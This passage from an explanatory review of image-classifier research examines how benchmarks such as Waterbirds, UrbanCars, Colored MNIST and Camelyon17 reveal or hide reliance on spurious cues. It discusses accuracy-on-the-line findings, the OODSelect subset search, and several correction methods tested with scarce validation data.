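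Whatever the explanation, the verdict applies to ranking training methods by worst-group accuracy on ImageNetBG, not to the background gap, which needs no groups. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that the gap still differs between models. One network pretrained on 3.6 billion images had a gap of 10.4 points when only its last layer was trained on ImageNet, and 4.4 points when the whole network was trained further. These differences do not show that the gap predicts accuracy in real use, and the flaws in how the images were made remain.

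### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of two simpler choices: group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling the groups, which had the best average over the valid ones.

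| New dataset | Closest valid benchmark | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
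| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Bell and colleagues count five successes out of eight, including one tie. Most gains are small. On average, the best method from the closest benchmark beats group DRO by about 0.3 points but trails resampling by about 0.5, mainly because it does badly on MetaShift. Even Waterbirds and Citybirds, which have the same birds and the same K, have different best methods. The best method on Waterbirds scores 88.5% on Citybirds, 2 points below the best method there.

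The advice to leave invalid benchmarks out of the average has somewhat better support. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, including CivilComments, which has no suitable partner for the other test.

Dollar Street is the closest of these datasets to a real problem. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and earlier research had found that image classifiers do worse outside Western countries. Bell and colleagues used 42 classes, with geographic regions as the groups, and report a low K. The benchmark with the closest K is NICO++ (−0.47), not MetaShift (0.18), so Dollar Street's K must be below about −0.15.

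A classifier can therefore do badly in some regions without a spurious correlation being the main cause. For example, a stove in one country may look unlike the stoves in the training set. Bell and colleagues ask whether methods for removing spurious correlations are the right way to reduce this Western bias. Researchers can use K to help answer that question, but only if they have already labelled the groups.

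### Removing one cue can raise reliance on another

Most of these benchmarks have a single planted cue, but UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues built, has two. Each image shows an urban or country car on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both conflict with it in only 0.25%.

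Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls when one or both cues conflict with the label. The table converts these losses into accuracies. "Subsampling" keeps an equal number of images from each labeled group and discards the rest.

| Training | Training proportions | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 97.6% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 28.8% |
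| Subsampling, object labels only | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampling, labels for both cues | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When the researchers balanced only the objects, the network stopped relying on them, but its accuracy on conflicting backgrounds fell by 49 points. The change would have looked completely successful on a benchmark that varied only the object. Measuring accuracy only on images where both cues conflicted would also have hidden the drop, because that accuracy rose slightly.

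Two things probably caused this. The object no longer predicted the label, while the background still did in 95% of images. Balancing also left about a tenth of the training set, so the network had fewer cars to learn from. Balancing both cues leaves about 1% of the set, which helps explain the low accuracy in the third row.

Methods that guess the cue can also reduce a network's reliance on one cue while increasing its reliance on another. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then gives more weight to the images it got wrong. On UrbanCars, an ordinarily trained network learns the background cue first and the object cue a little later. With one epoch of initial training, JTT cut the accuracy loss from conflicting backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the loss from conflicting objects from 11.2 to 13.3. With two epochs, the background loss rose to 23.3 points and the object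 loss fell to 5.3.

The Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, trains a separate last layer for each cue, using images with that cue altered, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. It handles both cues well, but someone has to know in advance which cues to alter.

There is weaker evidence from natural photographs that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, creating a test called ImageNet-W, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training the last layer on altered backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that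 increase amounts to three photographs, and the watermark's effect on overall accuracy shrank slightly.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

If better ordinary accuracy always brought better accuracy on new distributions, users could largely ignore special tests for spurious cues. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found evidence for such a relation in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They tested each model on ordinary images and on a shifted set, then fitted a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

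Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For animals photographed by new camera traps, it explained 88% for pretrained models and 54% for the others. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data usually moved it along the line, not away from it.

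Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. The pattern also failed under some kinds of artificial image noise. Even where the pattern holds, the loss of accuracy it predicts may be large.

*Accuracy on the line* became a common name for this pattern. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the relation can also be inverse. They refitted the last layer of each of ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, varying the random seed and training time. For nearly every network, ordinary accuracy rose as accuracy on the new hospital fell, at least over part of the range. This inverse relation was clearer when they used the gradient penalty from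 the four-part collages to make the classifiers differ. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, and on Waterbirds the trade-off appeared both between training methods and between epochs of the same run.

"ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets" attributes earlier studies' failure to find an inverse relation partly to their choice of models. When the paper pooled all ten of its networks and kept only classifiers trained for ten epochs, the inverse pattern disappeared from its own data. Studies that select models by ordinary accuracy can miss the pattern in the same way. For example, the Spawrious paper reported no relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, but all its methods scored 98% or 99% on ordinary data, which left almost no variation for detecting one.

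Both patterns follow from the simple arithmetic of a classifier that follows the cue on a share q of images and otherwise judges the object with accuracy a. The classifiers here are invented:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy (cue agrees) | Cue reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| q = 0.3, a = 0.8 | 86% | 56% |
| q = 0.3, a = 0.9 | 93% | 63% |
| q = 0.5, a = 0.9 | 95% | 45% |

The first two classifiers differ only in how well they recognise objects, so both accuracies rise together. The last two differ only in how often they follow the cue, so one accuracy rises as the other falls. A study can therefore find a positive or a negative relation between the two accuracies, depending on which kind of difference is larger among its models.

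In the original Colored MNIST, a model that switches from shape to colour gains ordinary accuracy but loses test accuracy. The dataset was designed to produce this effect, which depends on its wrong labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports more generally that noisy data combined with nuisance features can make the two accuracies negatively correlated, and that larger datasets may even worsen the problem.

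Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often inverse relations occur in practice. They point out that methods that use extra information about the Camelyon17 task beat all their classifiers on both measures, so other methods can improve on both even when one set of models shows a trade-off.

### When a positive relation makes a poor test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, carefully tuned, did about as well as specialised methods across the datasets in DomainBed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the datasets. If using every correlation in the training data also helps on the test data, relying on spurious cues does not lower a model's score. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance, and show that when these conditions hold,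 "accuracy on the line" disappears, meaning that models' accuracy on the original distribution no longer closely tracks their accuracy after the shift. Their audit found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line.

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, which often show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that detects tubes instead of collapsed lungs will score well on any test set where most of the patients with collapsed lungs have already been treated, and detecting tubes more accurately will raise its score. To expose the problem, a test needs enough patients with a collapsed lung and no tube.

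The argument is a strong reason not to rank methods on such datasets. But a dataset isn't proven harmless just because the two accuracies fall on a rising line across the tested models. In the invented example, the first two classifiers lie on such a line, and both lose 30 points when the cue reverses. Similarly, networks that are more accurate on ImageNet-9 also tend to do better on its random backgrounds, yet comparison with matching backgrounds shows that they still use the background. A matched control can therefore detect reliance on a cue even when the two accuracies rise together.

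A positive relation can also come from averaging over different kinds of image. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for images on which the relation is negative. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models, and record each one's ordinary accuracy and which OOD images it gets right.
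2. Choose how many images, S, the subset should have.
3. Search for the S images that give the lowest correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset.
4. Check that correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Image dataset | OOD images | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
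| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, one test hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another test hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset, although the subset makes up 77% of the images. This is possible if accuracy on the remaining images varies more between models. For example, a better model that loses 2 points on the subset and gains 20 points on the other 23% still gains about 3 points overall.

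The search was designed to find negative correlations, so the sizes of these subsets don't measure how often spurious cues matter. Step 4 guards against patterns that hold only for particular models. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. Wrong labels might explain some of them, because a better model will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong.

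In the chest X-ray subset, models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). A hospital with many such patients could choose the wrong model by looking at the average, whether or not a spurious cue caused the pattern.

### Correcting a biased model with little data

Waterbirds includes a validation set with balanced backgrounds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods without such a set. They used artificial and real images, with little training data and a very strong correlation between cue and label. Their validation set had the same correlation, so it too had very few examples where cue and label conflict.

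Two of the methods, group DRO and deep feature reweighting, are standard. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* trains the network further, with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) makes small changes to images that would change the network's answer, and uses the results as extra training data.

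The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. The comparison was not fully independent, since Bender had led the work that introduced CFKD. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to an already biased network, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training. This made the comparison more uniform but may have put group DRO at a disadvantage.

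Delzer and Bender's findings about the obstacles may matter more than their ranking of the methods. All the methods except CFKD need group labels. They tried both the true labels and labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups images by the parts that influenced the network's answer. This tool had trouble with complex features and very small groups, where users would most need it.

Choosing settings is also unreliable when a validation group is small. Without balancing, the Waterbirds validation set would have had about 14 images of waterbirds on land. If a classifier's true accuracy in that group were 80%, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than the differences between many published methods. Scores for methods tuned on a large, balanced validation set therefore reflect what those methods can do with good information about the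 groups, which a hospital with a few hundred scans may not have.

Results on Colored MNIST can depend on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on a version of the dataset, ordinary training trailed a greyscale model by 13 points with 500 training images but by only 3 points with 2,000. IRM's deficit shrank from 10 points to 2. A method tested at only one of these sizes could look much more or much less useful than at the other.

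### What a controlled benchmark can test without a forecast

Many of these criticisms concern the use of benchmarks to choose a method or predict its performance. Researchers can also use a benchmark to find out why a network fails, and a simple, artificial dataset can be better for this than a realistic one. When Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, they knew that nothing else had changed. Comparing scans from two hospitals doesn't isolate a single change in this way, because the patients, scanners and diagnoses may all differ.

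Work on accuracy on the line gives one reason to prefer constructed benchmarks. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable when the spurious correlation is reversed or sufficiently weak in the test data. Colored MNIST reverses the correlation, and Waterbirds and the randomised collages remove it, but natural datasets may do neither. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation, which would combine some of the realism of ordinary data with a known change.

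Failure on one well-made constructed dataset is also enough to refute the claim that a method removes any spurious cue, even if the task, such as classifying red and green digits, has no practical use. Success on such a dataset supports a narrower conclusion, because the planted cues are unusually easy to target. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes the cues in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds as simple and strongly shifting, which favours methods that use group information, and contrasts them with the subtler shifts in DomainBed.

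Predicting a classifier's accuracy in real use requires facts that no benchmark can supply, such as how often the cue will conflict with the label. Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of images in which the cue agrees with the label and on 60% of those in which it conflicts. If the images are otherwise the same in use, its accuracy will be 96.6% when 1% of them are conflicting and 85.9% when 30% are.
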